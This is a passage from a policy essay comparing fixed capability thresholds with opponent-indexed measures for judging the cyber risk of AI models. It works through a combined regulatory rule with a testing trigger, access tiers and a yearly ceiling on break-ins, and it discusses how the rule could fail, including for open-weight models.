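These measures can stay flat while outsiders become less safe. If attackers and banks both rise from 1800 to 2200 in the gap model, attackers still beat banks half the time, but their success rate against a clinic that stays at 1600 rises from 76% to 97%. The banks' new systems may add to the danger, because someone could steal a model built to find a bank's weaknesses and use it on the clinic.

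The choice of opponents can also decide the result. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) tested several automated defenders of simulated networks against attackers that followed search rules, and then against one that had learned by trial and error. Every defender did significantly worse against the trained attacker, which none had encountered before, possibly because it took a quicker route through software flaws, with fewer observable steps. A developer could similarly make its model look less capable of attack by testing it only against the best-defended bank in the country.

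Results also expire. KataGo's perfect record against the original attacker was correct, but it was no guide to how the program would do against the retrained one. A result against a specific opponent should have an expiry date, perhaps six months away, or sooner if either side releases a major update.

Access to private systems may be the hardest problem. Banks keep their fraud checks secret, and publishing a model's success rate against a named bank would help criminals choose a target. Testing against a public stand-in can reveal some weaknesses that private systems share, just as Wang and colleagues' attacker also beat other strong Go programs it had never trained against. But the stand-in may lack some of a real bank's protections or include others the bank doesn't have. A government tester could test the real systems in confidence and publish only a broad range for the success rate.

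### The case for fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold doesn't require a bank's cooperation. A company can announce it years ahead, and an outsider with access to the model can check whether the model has crossed it. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that thresholds set before development give developers and regulators time to prepare, which matters because protection against biological and cyber risks can take a long time to build. It adds that decisions may become more ad hoc without such thresholds. The Forum represents companies that write these thresholds, so it isn't neutral, but it concedes that capability thresholds can miss how people will use a system after release.

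*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adds that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. The paper is discussing limits on risk, but the point applies equally to limits on capability. A company that wants to release an expensive model can argue at length about which defenders are typical and how recent they should be, but it has much less to argue about if the rule specifies a test and a score.

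Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 training operations, is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so it should only pick out models for closer examination. A capability threshold is a better guide and should trigger safeguards. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, and would be ideal if anyone could estimate them reliably, but nobody can at present.

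They recommend deciding first how much risk is acceptable, then working out the capability at which a model would exceed it, and relying mainly on that capability threshold. In the gap model, that capability depends on the defender's strength, d. A threshold derived this way can stay fixed for a year or two, but whoever set it has to recalculate it when defenses change.

Some companies have written thresholds closer to risk itself. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) quotes Google's threshold, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply it, Google has to judge how well defenders would cope, and outsiders can hardly check that judgment. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied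 to risk. Thresholds that are both quantitative and tied to risk are hard to write in adversarial domains, because the easiest numbers to get come from static tests, which are only loosely tied to risk.

The case for fixed thresholds is much stronger where defense adapts slowly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that defenses against engineered pathogens would lag behind new threats, because cures are slow to develop, the pathogen multiplies in the meantime, and many viruses still have no cure. If d barely changes in ten years, testing against current defenses every year would give the same result and cost much more.

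They describe a similar lag in power grids and water systems. Operators may leave software unpatched for years or decades, because the equipment has to run without interruption or the software's maker has gone out of business. Google's Chrome browser gets frequent updates and can be much more resilient. The same model could therefore need a fixed threshold for its danger to power grids and an opponent-indexed measure for its danger to browsers.

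### A rule that uses both

A regulator could use a fixed threshold to decide which models to test and an opponent-indexed measure to decide what safeguards they need. A limit on total harm would then apply whatever the tests showed. With invented numbers, the rule might be:

- **Trigger:** a developer must test a model against defenders if it scores at least 60% on a static test of writing exploits.
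- **Safeguards:** anyone may use the model if it succeeds in under 10% of attacks on ordinary company networks. From 10% to 50%, only vetted users may. Above 50%, only a few selected defenders may.
- **Ceiling:** all AI models together may cause at most 1,000 serious break-ins a year. If a release would exceed that, the developer must restrict access further.

Suppose attackers would make 10,000 attempts a year with a model available to anyone, and 1,000 with one available only to vetted users. The table applies the rule to four situations.

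| Situation | Static score | Success against defenders | Break-ins from other models | Total if anyone can use it | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, current defenses | 90% | 6% | 200 | 800 | Anyone |
| Weaker model, neglected defenses | 65% | 55% | 200 | 5,700 | Selected defenders |
| Strong model, current defenses, many break-ins already | 90% | 6% | 800 | 1,400 | Vetted users |
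| Weakest model, neglected defenses | 50% | 20%, but nobody tests it | 200 | 2,200 | Anyone |

A fixed threshold of 80% would have restricted the strong model and released the one that scored 65%, even though the one released succeeds nine times as often against the defenders it would meet. An opponent-indexed measure alone would have released the strong model even when other models were already causing 800 break-ins. The ceiling prevents that. With access limited to vetted users, the strong model adds 60 break-ins instead of 600, for a total of 860. The ceiling also limits the slow drift that comparisons with competitors' models allow.

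The rule fails for the weakest model, which scores too low to trigger testing, so nobody learns that it could push break-ins to more than twice the ceiling. The trigger is itself a fixed threshold, and it is too high for neglected networks. Lowering it to 40% would catch this model but also require testing many harmless ones. That is probably worthwhile, since a test costs much less than a wave of break-ins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers' frameworks already differ in how large a buffer they leave between evaluations and thresholds. The regulator should also reset the trigger every year to suit the weakest defenders it wants to protect.

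### What could still go wrong

The ceiling depends on a guess about how many attacks people will attempt. If they made 20,000 attempts with the strong model instead of 10,000, that model alone would cause 1,200 break-ins and exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest having different assessors estimate different steps. Here, one team could measure the success rate, and another with no stake in the release could estimate the number of attempts.

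Under a shared ceiling, the regulator also has to divide the remaining allowance among developers. A company whose strong model faces restrictions because rivals have used up 800 break-ins of the allowance could fairly object that its model is no more dangerous than theirs. If the first to release gets the largest share, every developer has a reason to hurry. The regulator could instead tighten access to all the models at once, but companies that had already sold access would resist.

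There is also no agreement on how high a ceiling should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Attacks on power grids would need their own limit, much lower than the one for ordinary break-ins.

Many industries soften the cutoff by using two limits. British nuclear regulators consider the risk from a plant unacceptable if a member of the public has more than a one in 10,000 chance of being killed by it each year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million. Between those limits, operators commonly keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI regulator could require extra safeguards at 500 break-ins a year and refuse further general releases at 1,000. Developers would then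 have less to gain from releasing a system just before the limit is reached.

The combined rule works worst for open-weight models. It assumes that a developer can restrict access when a test result expires, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model. A success rate of 6% against this year's defenses is weak evidence of safety if attackers can keep improving their methods with the same model while some networks go without updates. Testers should therefore try an open-weight model against the oldest defenses likely to remain in use for as long as the model does. For a water plant whose software nobody can update, this test would work almost like a fixed threshold.
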